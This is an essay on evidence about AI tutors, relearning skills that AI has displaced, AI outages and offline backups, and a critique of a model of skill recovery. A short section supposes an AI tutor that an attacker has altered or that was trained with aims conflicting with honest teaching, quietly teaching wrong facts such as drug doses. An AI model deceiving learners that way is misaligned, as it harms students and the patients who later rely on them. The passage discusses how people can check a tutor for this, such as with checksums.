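The largest gain in a well-known trial comes from a Harvard physics course. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, a 2025 paper, compares an AI tutor with classes in which students solve problems together and get feedback from a lecturer. The 194 students were in two groups, each of which had two lessons. Miller and Kestin, two of the researchers, report that students learned faster with the AI tutor and gained nearly one standard deviation.

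The comparison is impressive because the class was already good. But KQED reports that Greg Kestin, who taught it, had given the tutor the feedback notes he planned to use himself. The program also encouraged students to try each problem before it revealed the answer. The trial therefore shows how well AI can deliver an expert teacher's lesson. It is weaker evidence that AI could teach a skill that has no teachers left, because nobody could write the notes.

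De Simone and colleagues tested a six-week English programme at nine secondary schools in Nigeria. They randomly chose pupils from a group of volunteers to attend up to twelve 90-minute sessions after school. The pupils worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, while teachers supplied the opening prompts and kept them on task. The programme raised English scores by about 0.23 standard deviations, and scores on the schools' own end-of-year English exam by 0.21. However, it also gave pupils up to 18 hours of extra study, so the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the added time.

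A larger trial in Sierra Leone avoided this problem by using AI in ordinary mathematics lessons. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 pupils in 48 classes. Half the classes used Google's Gemini in about half their lessons for eight weeks. Pupils again worked in pairs, and teachers planned each lesson. Those classes finished 0.26 standard deviations ahead of the others, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.49. Google was evaluating its own product, but an outside organisation wrote and ran the tests.

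Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained more. On the trial's estimates, a pupil who started one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06. This is a concern if a country needs to train many people quickly, though the country might be able to choose those most likely to learn.

In both trials, the estimated gains equal more than a year of ordinary schooling, mostly because pupils in poorer countries typically learn little in a year. Google and Fab AI calculate that 0.26 standard deviations equals 1.2 to 1.7 years of schooling, which implies that pupils normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year. The trials therefore don't show that AI could fit a year of surgical training into eight weeks.

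Choosing the order of practice problems to suit each student can also help. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a programming course for 1,047 high-school students in Taipei. All the students had the same lessons and chatbot. For some, an algorithm chose each practice problem based on how they were doing, while the others got a fixed sequence. After five months, the first group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on an exam taken without devices.

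These trials are among the more encouraging ones. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford reviewed the evidence on generative AI in education. Of the 1,686 papers they collected, only 52 met their standard for showing cause and effect. Learning was more likely to improve when students used AI to understand material than when they used it to produce work, but neither use helped consistently. The largest trial of an AI tutor in the review, by Oreopoulos and colleagues, followed 6,997 American pupils aged about 11 to 14. The tutor slowed their mathematics practice and produced no overall gain on a later test.

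Walker and colleagues also found no evidence yet that AI produces lasting gains. Several studies tested students again only a few days later. Barcaui tested students after 45 days, and those who had prepared a presentation with ChatGPT did worse than those who had used ordinary sources. The ChatGPT group had also spent 3.2 hours preparing instead of 5.8, so they may have remembered less because they had studied less. Even then, using AI would reduce what people remember if it led them to study less.

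Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn an unfamiliar subject and write an essay, which kept study time almost equal. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later, although the later result could be due to chance. Most of those who used AI asked it mainly for explanations. The few who mainly had it write for them submitted much better essays that day, but had no advantage when they wrote another essay alone a week later.

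### Learning at work with an AI assistant

People at work usually want to finish a job, and learning is a by-product. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 mostly junior software engineers a programming task using Trio, a package of ready-made code that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole program if asked. All knew that a quiz would follow. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. They averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without AI, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code.

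Anthropic, the AI company that carried out the study, grouped 24 of the AI users by how they had worked.

| How the engineer used AI | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65 |
| Left all the code to AI | 4 | 19.5 | 39 |
| Began with questions, then left the code to AI | 4 | 22 | 35 |
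| Relied on AI to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24 |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, so they learned roughly as much as the engineers without AI. The groups are tiny, though, and the engineers chose how to work, so the more curious or capable ones may have ended up in the higher-scoring groups. Engineers without AI made more mistakes with Trio, and the researchers suspect that fixing those mistakes taught them how to find errors.

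Some workers do seem to learn from AI. Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents whose software suggested replies during conversations. When the software failed, agents who had used it kept some of their improvement. They could see how customers reacted to each suggestion, whereas someone who copies a finished program doesn't get that feedback. Contractor and Reyes mention another experiment, by Autor and colleagues, in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones, perhaps because the senior lawyers knew enough to judge the drafts. If so, AI might help former practitioners refresh a skill more than it helps people who never had it.

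### Teaching skills that need hands

An AI tutor can read a student's essay or code, but it usually can't see how someone is holding a tool. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether chatbots could still help beginners with practical laboratory work. The study gave 153 people, most of them undergraduates with little laboratory experience, eight weeks to complete a series of tasks. About half could use leading AI models and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Both groups were taught only safety and how to use AI.

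Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group tended to get further before they failed, and more of them completed one of the easier tasks, though that difference could be due to chance. So few people finished that the results are compatible with AI making people anywhere from about a quarter as likely to finish to more than two and a half times as likely.

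Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it let them watch somebody do the work. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping. The chatbots often made technical mistakes in one of the harder tasks. AI models have advanced a lot since mid-2025, so a repeat of the trial might well find a clearer benefit. But improved written instructions still wouldn't tell a learner what their hands were doing wrong. The trial's result fits Collins's finding that laser builders struggled to learn from people who knew all the details but had never built a laser.

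Cameras and sensors can supply some of the missing feedback. Learner welders usually practise alone in a booth, where glare and noise make it hard for an instructor to watch and correct them. In *WeldAR*, Xu, Purnamasari and colleagues (2026) fitted a headset inside a welding helmet and attached a tracker to the torch. The headset showed learners whether the torch's distance, angles and speed were right. They compared this with instructional videos by having 24 beginners try both methods in a single 90-minute session.

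On the first test without guidance, people who had trained with the headset did better than those who had watched videos, mainly because they controlled their speed and one of the torch angles better. The headset group also kept up its performance after switching to videos. The study didn't compare the headset with an instructor who could correct the learner, and it tested people immediately after training. It scored how they moved the torch, but a learner could move it correctly and still produce a weak weld, for example by failing to clean the metal.

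The headset is also not an AI tutor in the usual sense, because it compared each movement with ranges taken from welding standards. Somebody first had to know which four measurements mattered and what their values should be. The makers of Fogbank could not have built such a system, because they didn't know that their product depended on an impurity. *ViSTAR* (2026) uses a language model to turn measurements of a basketball player's movements into spoken-style advice. It tested the quality of that advice and whether players found it useful, but not how much they improved over a season.

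Surgical simulators record every movement, so they suit automated coaching. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* combines four studies with 268 participants. Learners with an AI tutor scored 0.20 points higher on a scale that experts use to rate surgical technique, but the reviewers have little confidence in this result. The AI group also found the training more mentally demanding. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* covers three trials with 281 medical students, none of whom had operated before. In one trial, students did better with the AI tutor than with a human expert, and in another there was no significant difference.

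An AI tutor that matched an expert would be valuable where experts are scarce. But in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, a trial of simulated brain surgery, students practised only parts of an operation, with no patient at risk, and human experts still had to rate their technique. Afterwards, 22 of the 23 students who had used the AI tutor said they would prefer to learn from both AI and an expert.

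### What AI tutors could add to relearning

The skills AI can teach mostly through text are probably much the same ones people could relearn from books, such as mathematics, bookkeeping and programming. Someone learning to weld also needs metal, equipment, many hours of practice, and a person or sensor to detect mistakes.

None of these trials took a beginner to professional competence. Taipei's five-month programming course was an introduction, and the surgical trials did not train surgeons. Better evidence may be slow to arrive. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled experiments can measure learning but only in small groups, while AI companies' data cover huge numbers of people but mostly show them using skills they already have.

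Faster teaching of theory would shorten professional training only slightly. If a trade takes three years to learn, one in the classroom and two under supervision, an AI tutor that doubled the speed of the classroom part would cut the total to two and a half years. In the earlier example of 100 experts with four trainees each, the country would reach 12,500 practitioners after seven and a half years instead of nine.

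AI could make a bigger difference by letting each expert supervise more people. Doubling the number of trainees per expert would give the same country almost six times as many practitioners after nine years. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a British trial in which 17 human tutors supervised an AI that taught mathematics by text. The 165 pupils learned at least as much with the supervised AI as with human tutors. But checking a written message is much easier than watching a trainee's hands, so an expert welder or surgeon might not be able to supervise many more people.

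AI might also help new graduates teach sooner. Walker and colleagues describe an American trial by Wang and colleagues in which 900 tutors taught 1,800 pupils, and some of the tutors received suggestions from AI as they taught. The pupils of those tutors mastered more topics, and pupils of the least experienced and lowest-rated tutors benefited most. But in a trial in Turkey by Sungu and colleagues, when teachers had a general AI assistant, pupils of the weaker teachers did worse. Those teachers had used it mainly to produce teaching materials, which they hardly revised. Specific advice that inexperienced teachers can act on may help them more than finished lessons they can't judge.

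### Keeping up the effort when AI could do the task

Learners may use even a good AI tutor poorly if it lets them avoid working things out themselves. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes a 12-week training programme for more than 200 chess students. Everyone received tips from AI at important moments in a game, but half could also press a button for help at any time. Students with the button improved by 30%, while those without it improved by 64%.

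The button did the most harm on problems that were difficult but within students' reach. Using it on very easy or very hard problems made little difference. Students with the button also played 24% fewer training games, and many said that using it made their successes less satisfying. They knew they were relying on it too much, yet their requests rose from about five per game in the first week to 11 in the last. The most motivated students were harmed less, but stronger players came to rely on the button as easily as beginners did. Since every student had some AI help, the experiment doesn't show whether AI was better than ordinary chess training.

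*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people solving logic puzzles also used help more when it cost them less. Outside experiments, a chatbot usually costs a student almost nothing. In a study included in Walker and colleagues' review, Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3.2 million records from an online mathematics platform. After ChatGPT appeared, older students spent less time on word problems, which they could easily paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. In later supervised tests, their odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. Rismanchian told FutureEd that this "cognitive surrender" might also be happening in writing and science. However, the researchers couldn't observe which students had used a chatbot.

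Exams without AI give people a reason to practise properly, but they may not be enough. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users who showed signs of letting AI replace practice tended to improve more slowly. This pattern did not appear among those who had reached the teams for two elite international contests. The paper suggests that people who had let AI do their practice were less likely to qualify. If so, the contests identified skilled people without making everyone else work harder.

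Teachers may be better than exams at keeping learners working. In Sierra Leone, where teachers ran the lessons, only 5% of pupils' conversations with Gemini were mainly attempts to get an answer. Google and Fab AI note that often only about 5% of people voluntarily take up new educational tools, but 69% of the pupils in the Gemini classes used it for at least the 12 hours requested. A society that wanted to revive a skill while AI could still do the work would therefore probably need classes and teachers, even if every learner had a good AI tutor at home. If an emergency stopped AI from doing the work, people would have a much stronger reason to learn, but they might also lose the tutor.

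## When the AI needed for teaching is itself unavailable

People most need an old skill when the AI that replaced it has failed, and the same failure may also disable the AI tutor. For example, if a fleet's navigation AI stopped working, its officers would urgently need sextant lessons, but the tutor might run in the same data centre as the navigation AI.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI works on 99% of days, and that people need the old skill on 0.1% of those days but on half of the days when AI is down. Over 100,000 days, they would need the skill on 99 of the 99,000 days with AI and on 500 of the 1,000 days without it. AI would therefore be unavailable to teach the skill on 500 of the 599 days when people needed it, or about 83%, even though it worked on 99% of all days.

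The general formula is

share of need without a tutor = d·n₁ / (d·n₁ + (1 − d)·n₀)

Here d is the share of days when AI is down, n₁ is how often people need the skill on those days, and n₀ is how often they need it on other days. More reliable AI helps: if it worked on 99.9% of days, the tutor would be missing in only 33% of the cases where people need it, and there would be far fewer of those cases. But as the accountants at AccComp found, people stop keeping up their skills when software never seems to fail. If they then needed help on every day without AI, instead of on half of those days, the 33% would rise to 50%.

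The calculation assumes that the AI tutor always fails together with the AI that does the work. If the tutor ran on a separate system and was down on a random 1% of days, it would be unavailable in about 1% of the cases where the other AI failed. The risk therefore depends on what the two systems share, which could be a company, a building, a power grid or a government that can switch both off.

Counting days also doesn't show how long each failure lasts. AI that is down 1% of the time could fail for a quarter of an hour every day or for a year once a century. The daily failure would end before anyone had finished a lesson. During the year-long failure, people would have a year to relearn the skill, but no AI tutor.

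### Outages and withdrawn access

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages at about the same time. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that a routing error kept some people out of ChatGPT for about half an hour and some Grok services had problems for about three and a half hours. According to Walker's *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026), such outages are common, but it is unusual for all three services to fail at once.

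Nobody can relearn a trade in three hours, even with a tutor, so during a short outage people have to rely on the skill they still have or wait. Afterwards, the employer knows which jobs stopped, and staff can start lessons with the AI tutor that afternoon.

In June 2026 a US government order made two of Anthropic's models unavailable for much longer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order, which it received on 12 June, required it to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone, which it did immediately. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that officials lifted the controls about two and a half weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to several security commitments.

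Almost every way of relearning a skill remains available after this kind of loss. Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models kept working, and customers still had books and human teachers. A wider ban would do more harm. A country with no AI of its own could lose its AI workers and AI tutors on the same evening if the United States cut it off from every American model. It would still have electricity, computers, libraries and retired workers, so it could relearn whatever people and books can teach, though more slowly. But it would need to have downloaded any backup model beforehand, since the order in June left customers no time to prepare.

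### Losing networks, power or chips for years

If the internet failed for months, people would lose access to AI in distant data centres but could still use a model or an encyclopedia stored on a local computer. A long power failure would be much worse because, once generators ran out of fuel, people could learn only from paper and from each other. They would also have more urgent things to learn than the skill they first noticed they had lost, and experienced engineers would be busy restoring the grid when others wanted them to teach.

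A loss of new chips would take effect more slowly. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and a war there could stop deliveries for years, but existing chips would keep working until they wore out. Meta's 2024 paper on training its Llama 3 models gives some idea of how long that might take. Over 54 days, faults in 16,384 graphics processors or their memory interrupted training 220 times, which is equivalent to faults in about 9% of the processors each year. At that rate, if every fault were permanent and Meta replaced nothing, about 39% of the processors would still work after ten years.

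The real figure would probably be higher, because technicians can fix some faults and these processors were running at full load. A society that could no longer buy chips might therefore have several years to train people with the AI it still had. But it would have to reserve some of its shrinking computing power for teaching while hospitals and factories wanted it for immediate work.

### A tutor that people can no longer trust

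An AI tutor could also be running but untrustworthy. An attacker might have altered it, or its training might have given it aims that conflict with honest teaching. This could be harder to deal with than an outage because students may not notice. For example, a medical student would probably still think highly of a tutor that taught one wrong drug dose in a thousand.

Relearning can continue without the AI tutor if students can check their lessons against real results, as navigators and programmers can. A trainee doctor would need an expert to check what the tutor taught, and might have been using the tutor only because there were too few experts.

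A second AI can help if it doesn't share the first one's faults. But companies train their models on much of the same text, and sometimes on each other's output, so two AI tutors may make the same mistake. A copy of the model saved before the trouble began is a better safeguard. Its owner can calculate a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with one recorded earlier. If the two match, nobody has altered the copy since then, although the model may already have been unreliable when it was saved.

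### Whether several AI systems would fail together

An optimist can reply that AI services rarely all fail at once. According to *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages* (Schoon, 2026), Google reported no Gemini outage on 3 September, although more users than usual complained of problems. Many students who lost ChatGPT that morning could probably have switched to Gemini.

If three systems were each down on 1% of days and failed independently, all three would be down on one day in a million, or about once in 2,700 years. But if something knocked out all three on one day in a thousand, they would fail together about every three years, and adding a fourth system with the same weakness would not help.

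AI companies share some equipment. Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, traced an outage to its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Xinhua found no public confirmation that the three companies' outages had a common cause.

Even an imperfect backup tutor would be useful. In the first example, one that worked on 90% of the days of need when the main AI was down would reduce the share of need without a tutor from 83% to about 8%. If it worked on only half of those days, the share would be 42%. The optimist can therefore offer backup tutors as a good answer to software faults and disputes with one supplier. They are a much less convincing answer to a war or a long power failure, which could stop several systems at once and also leave people with far more to relearn.

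### Running a tutor on a local machine

An open-weight model on a local machine is the most obvious backup, because it needs no internet connection and its supplier can't switch it off. The computer mainly needs enough memory to hold the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training:

memory in gigabytes ≈ billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, has 117 billion parameters, mostly stored in about four bits each, so it takes up a little over 60 gigabytes. It can run on one large data-centre processor or a desktop computer with plenty of memory. The smaller gpt-oss-20b needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model from November 2025 with about a trillion parameters, takes up roughly 600 gigabytes and needs a powerful server or several linked machines.

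A local model can also be fast enough for teaching. To produce each word fragment, gpt-oss-120b uses only about five billion of its parameters, or 2.7 gigabytes. A desktop whose memory supplies 80 gigabytes a second could therefore produce up to about 30 fragments a second, faster than most people read.

Small models are much better at reasoning than at remembering facts. In OpenAI's tests, both gpt-oss models solved about 92% of the problems from a difficult school mathematics competition without other software. On SimpleQA's deliberately hard factual questions, without web search, the smaller model answered 7% correctly and 91% wrongly, and the larger one answered 17% correctly and 78% wrongly. Newer models may do better, but a small file can hold only so many facts. The compressed text of the English Wikipedia is larger than the gpt-oss-20b file.

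A small model might therefore explain a navigator's calculation well but invent a figure that should come from the almanac. It would be safer to give the model reference books to search and let the learner see the page it used. Experts should also test the model on the skill while they are still available to mark its answers.

Someone also has to know how to keep the computer running, which includes replacing a failed power supply, installing software without the internet and keeping the electricity on. If a society had handed that work to AI as well, it would have to relearn how to maintain computers before it could use one to relearn anything else.

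### Encyclopedias, manuals and archives

Reference works need much less computing power. The non-profit Kiwix distributes copies of Wikipedia and other websites for offline use. The English Wikipedia with pictures is roughly 110 gigabytes, so it fits on a memory card, and a cheap single-board computer can serve it to a whole classroom. Wikipedia explains how a reactor works but isn't meant to train operators, so a useful collection would also need the operators' manuals and recordings of them at work.

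Digital copies last only if people look after them. Backblaze, an American storage company, reported that 1.57% of its roughly 300,000 hard drives failed in 2024. Suppose an archive keeps three copies on separate drives that fail independently at that rate. If someone checks every year and replaces any that have failed, the chance of losing all three copies within thirty years is about one in 8,600. If nobody checks, it is about one in 19. Old drives fail more often than new ones, so the real risk from neglect would be higher.

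Solid-state drives, which most laptops use, are less suitable for years of storage in a cupboard. The industry standard for consumer drives requires a drive at the end of its rated life to keep data for a year without power at 30°C. A new drive should keep data much longer, but it can't be relied on to preserve the manuals for twenty years.

A disc can also outlast the machines that read it. In 1986 the BBC published a survey of British life on laserdiscs to mark 900 years since the Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of England. Historians who know Latin can still read the 1086 book. But by the early 2000s hardly any working players for the discs were left, and specialists had to write software that imitated the original computer.

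In 2020 GitHub, a website where programmers share code, tried to avoid this problem by storing 21 terabytes of software on reels of film in a disused coal mine in Svalbard, in the Arctic. The film is supposed to last a thousand years, and the reels include instructions that a person can read with a magnifying lens. But most of the archive is encoded, so anyone who found it would still need a scanner, a computer and somebody who could write a program to decode it.

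Acid-free paper can last several centuries and needs no electricity, but a printed manual may be out of date long before it decays. The table lists the people each backup depends on.

| Backup | Equipment needed | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | A computer with enough memory, and electricity | Technicians to repair it, and experts to test its answers |
| Offline encyclopedia | Almost any computer or phone | Someone to copy it to new drives and update it |
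| Printed manual | Dry storage | Editors to revise it when the equipment changes |
| Film archive | A scanner and a computer | Specialists to decode the files and run old software |

Few organisations would notice if these people left, because nothing goes wrong until somebody needs the backup. A training college could easily test whether it still has a backup by disconnecting a classroom from the internet for a week and trying to teach a course with only what was in the room.

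### Knowledge that people never had

AI increasingly discovers things that no person understands. If the AI then disappeared, people would have to learn them for the first time, perhaps without anyone to explain them. The usual measure of savings, which compares relearning time with original learning time, wouldn't apply because nobody had learned them before.

Mathematicians have been arguing about this throughout 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof has 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean code humans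 have ever written. On 21 November, independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that it was correct.

Alpöge did not release a version for people to read. He said it would have about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). He also thought most of it would turn out to be unnecessary. At ten pages per working day, one mathematician would need about 24 years to read it all. A hundred people could divide the reading, but somebody would still have to work out how the parts fit together.

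If every AI model vanished tomorrow, mathematicians could still recheck the proof with ordinary software and use the theorem in their own work. But they would not know why the hypothesis is true, and they would have lost the tool best able to help them find out.

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published in September, contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. It describes how mathematicians normally discuss and simplify a new proof until a student can learn it from a textbook. The medallists warned that AI companies were releasing results too quickly for this process, and that without people willing to do the work, "the crucial human transmission chain between mathematicians would be lost." Akshay Venkatesh, another medallist, had already said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026)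 that mathematicians might lose direct experience of understanding mathematics.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He called understanding a luxury in some sense. Mathematicians often use theorems they don't fully understand, and some human proofs are already too long for one person to absorb. He compared AI with satellite positioning, which lets anyone find their location without expertise, and said nobody regrets that convenience.

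Nguyen is right that people can safely use many things they don't understand, as long as someone or something has checked them. But the comparison with satellites is less reassuring than it sounds, because some people still taught the sextant when the US Navy wanted to use it again. If no person had ever learned to navigate without satellites, and the AI that could do it was unavailable, the Navy would have needed a research programme to work out how, with no guarantee of success.

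In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further than the medallists and argue that something people can't understand isn't a proof at all. This is mainly a dispute about the word "proof". Under either definition, the theorem is established and nobody could yet teach a student why it holds.

People can sometimes catch up with what an AI has done. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked an earlier AI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis. This work will be easiest while they can still ask an AI about each step, so it makes sense to start before AI becomes unavailable. Someone also has to reward the work. In a reply that Proofs and Prompts published alongside Nguyen's, M. Levent Doğan pointed out that universities have long judged mathematicians by how many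 papers they publish, so they can hardly object when machines produce results efficiently.

Proofs are a mild case, because a correct proof stays correct after its author is gone. A method for running a power grid has to adapt to new equipment and weather, so a record of what an AI did last year would soon be of little use. Operators might go back to how people ran the grid before AI, if anyone still knew how, and accept higher costs and more power cuts. But if engineers had built a grid too complicated for people to control, they would have to simplify it before the old skills were useful again.

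## Whether recovery can finish before the skill is needed

A country whose engineers had to simplify the power grid before people could run it would need some way of getting through the months or years that this took. Whether it could depends on timing. A lost skill comes back soon enough if

time to notice the loss + time to assemble teachers and tools + time to learn + time to train enough people ≤ buffer time

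The left-hand side is the recovery time. "Time to learn" covers the first class of trainees, and "time to train enough people" covers the classes after that. Adding the steps makes the test slightly too strict, because some can overlap. For example, a college can order equipment while it is still looking for instructors.

Manufacturers already use a similar test. In 2011, floods in Thailand hit a company that supplied one of Ford's suppliers, and Ford had to stop making one of its most profitable product lines worldwide. *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that Ford developed with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For each supplier's site, the system compares the time to recover from a disruption with the time to survive, which is how long Ford could keep up full production without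 the site by using stocks and other suppliers. The Conference Board's *Find the Weak Link in Your Supply Chain* gives the rule that the time to survive should be longer than the time to recover at every site.

Ford can use this method without first estimating how likely a flood or fire is. A government could likewise test a skill without predicting how AI might fail. Ford's results also suggest that most skills would need little attention. Of 4,534 sites, 2,773 could have stopped work without costing Ford any production, while stoppages at 408 would have had a very large effect. Some of the worst risks came from cheap parts and suppliers that Ford had not considered strategic, and a country might also find that some of its indispensable skills are ones it had considered unimportant.

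### Navigators, factory workers and submarine designers

Ships' officers should easily be able to relearn sextant navigation in time. If satellite positioning failed for good, everyone at sea would notice within hours. A two-week course would leave plenty of time for practice, because officers already know how to read charts and plan a voyage, and the US Navy's school in Newport covers the subject in 26 hours. If it took a week to find 1,000 instructors, and each taught 20 officers at a time, they would have trained 20,000 officers after three weeks and 40,000 after five. The International Energy Agency requires its oil-importing members to hold stocks worth at least 90 days of net imports, so for oil at least, stocks could replace lost imports for about 13 weeks.

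If ships had to return to celestial navigation, sextants might run out before teachers did. Peter Trogdon, whose company sells them, told the Los Angeles Times (2015) that people buy only a few thousand a year. But ships could need fewer sextants if they crossed the ocean in groups, with one good navigator leading ten ships. The newspaper also reports that a skilled navigator may be able to fix a position to within 1.5 miles, which is close enough until land is in sight.

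For many of its car parts, Ford would start losing production before workers could relearn the skills needed to make them. Simchi-Levi and colleagues found many suppliers whose loss would cut Ford's production within a week. In a 2007 study of American submarine design, RAND estimated that production skills take about three to four years to mature. Work in a car-parts factory is usually easier to learn than work in a shipyard, but even if ten weeks of training were enough, Ford would lose output for more than nine weeks.

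A country can go without new cars for longer than Ford can, because a shortage does little serious harm. But a patient with a burst appendix can't wait a week, let alone the twenty months that even a greatly accelerated surgical residency might take. No improvement in teaching could train surgeons in time, so a country has to keep enough of them in practice all the time. If it hadn't, retraining would still be worth starting at once, because people would suffer until it finished.

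Whether a new submarine arrived on time could depend on whether the shipyard kept its designers between projects. In 2007 American designers were finishing the Virginia class, and the Navy did not plan to start another class for years. Its Ohio-class missile submarines would begin to retire in 2029. RAND assumed that a new design would take 15 years from first concepts to first delivery, so a design begun in 2014 would be just in time. But if the Electric Boat shipyard let its designers go and hired again in 2014, the work would take about three years longer, and the first replacement would arrive in 2032.

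Keeping about 800 designers and engineers through the gap would remove the delay. The Navy could also start in 2009 and spread the same work over 20 years, so most of the designers would never run out of work. Or it could delay the need for new boats by accepting a smaller fleet. It wanted 14 missile submarines, but RAND's figures imply that with ten, it would not need the first new boat until 2033, by which time even the late design would be ready.

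The Navy knew decades in advance roughly when its old submarines would wear out, but a country probably couldn't predict when AI would fail, so it would have to be prepared all the time.

### The claim that recovery would take centuries

In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han argue that a society that delegated its work to AI for a decade "would require centuries of sustained AI-free practice to recover." If they are right, almost no skill could be recovered before it was needed.

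Their model measures a society's skill, H, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (full skill). D is the share of work that people delegate to AI, and skill changes at the rate

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

Here α is the learning rate, β is the rate of forgetting, and ε is the capacity to restart from nothing, for example with the help of schools and manuals. If the AI disappears, D is zero, which leaves

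dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)

Learning builds on existing skill, so it is slow at first, when people have little. It speeds up as their skill grows, then slows again as they approach full skill.

The argument that recovery would take centuries is based on how slowly it starts. When H is zero, skill grows at only αε, so the paper gives the timescale of recovery as 1/(αε). With its usual values of α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this is 2,000 time units, which the paper says is roughly how long a society would take to reach half of full skill.

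That figure treats learning as if it never sped up. Solving the equation allows for the acceleration. The fraction 1/((H + ε)(1 − H)) splits into two simpler ones, each of which integrates to a logarithm, and the time from H = 0 to H = 0.5 is

t = ln[(0.5 + ε)/(0.5ε)] / (α(1 + ε))

With the same values, this gives about 92 time units instead of 2,000. For a society that starts at H = 0.01, the equation gives almost exactly the 28 and 78 units that the paper reports elsewhere for ε = 0.25 and 0.01.

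The table compares the two calculations for different values of ε, with α measured per year.

| ε | 1/(αε), α = 1 (years) | Solved time to half skill, α = 1 (years) | Solved time to half skill, α = 0.013 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.4 | 110 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 4.6 | 350 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 9.2 | 710 |

Recovery time grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, so cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles it. For the same reason, a country that starts with ten experts instead of 100 recovers only about four years later if graduates can teach immediately. According to the paper, removing AI completely can't restore a skill once it has reached zero. In the equation, this is true only if ε is exactly zero, in which case nobody could have learned the skill in the first place.

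Whether recovery takes years or centuries therefore depends mostly on α. Its value of 0.013 comes from the mathematics scores of 15-year-olds in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. The paper doesn't state the unit, but its data are organized by calendar year, so α is presumably per year. Over the plausible range of 0.008 to 0.038, recovery from nothing would take between 120 and 570 years when ε is 0.01.

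School scores are a poor guide to how fast people can relearn a skill. Park and colleagues could not observe a recovery because no country in their data gave up the internet. A national average may also take decades to change, even though each pupil counted in it learned mathematics from scratch in about ten years.

Even if 0.013 were right, the same data would not support the claim about a decade of delegation. The rate of forgetting estimated from them is only 0.004 a year, so ten years of complete delegation would reduce skill by about 4%. In the paper, the average for OECD countries, most of them rich, was H = 0.64 in 2003. That decade of delegation would lower it to about 0.61, and recovery would take about eight years.

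In the paper's simulations, people forget faster (β = 0.03), but α is also higher (0.05). If people delegated completely to the AI, their skill would take about 146 time units to fall from 0.8 to 0.01. If they then lost the AI, they would need about 105 units to get back to 0.8. Recovery would therefore be somewhat faster than the loss, although the paper describes it as orders of magnitude slower.

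A better way to estimate α for a whole society is to use the initial growth rate of the number of practitioners. If that number grows fivefold every three years, as in the earlier example of 100 experts with four trainees each, α is ln 5 / 3, or about 0.54 a year. With ε at 0.01, society would reach half of full skill in about eight and a half years. If graduates had to wait three years before teaching, it would take about 15 years. These figures are only illustrations, but they depend on things a training college can measure, such as course length and the number of trainees per teacher.

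Park and colleagues are more cautious about another main result, that human skill collapses suddenly in their simulations once AI is about 85% as capable as a human expert. They write that existing evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not this threshold, which people should treat as a hypothesis until long-term studies have tested it.

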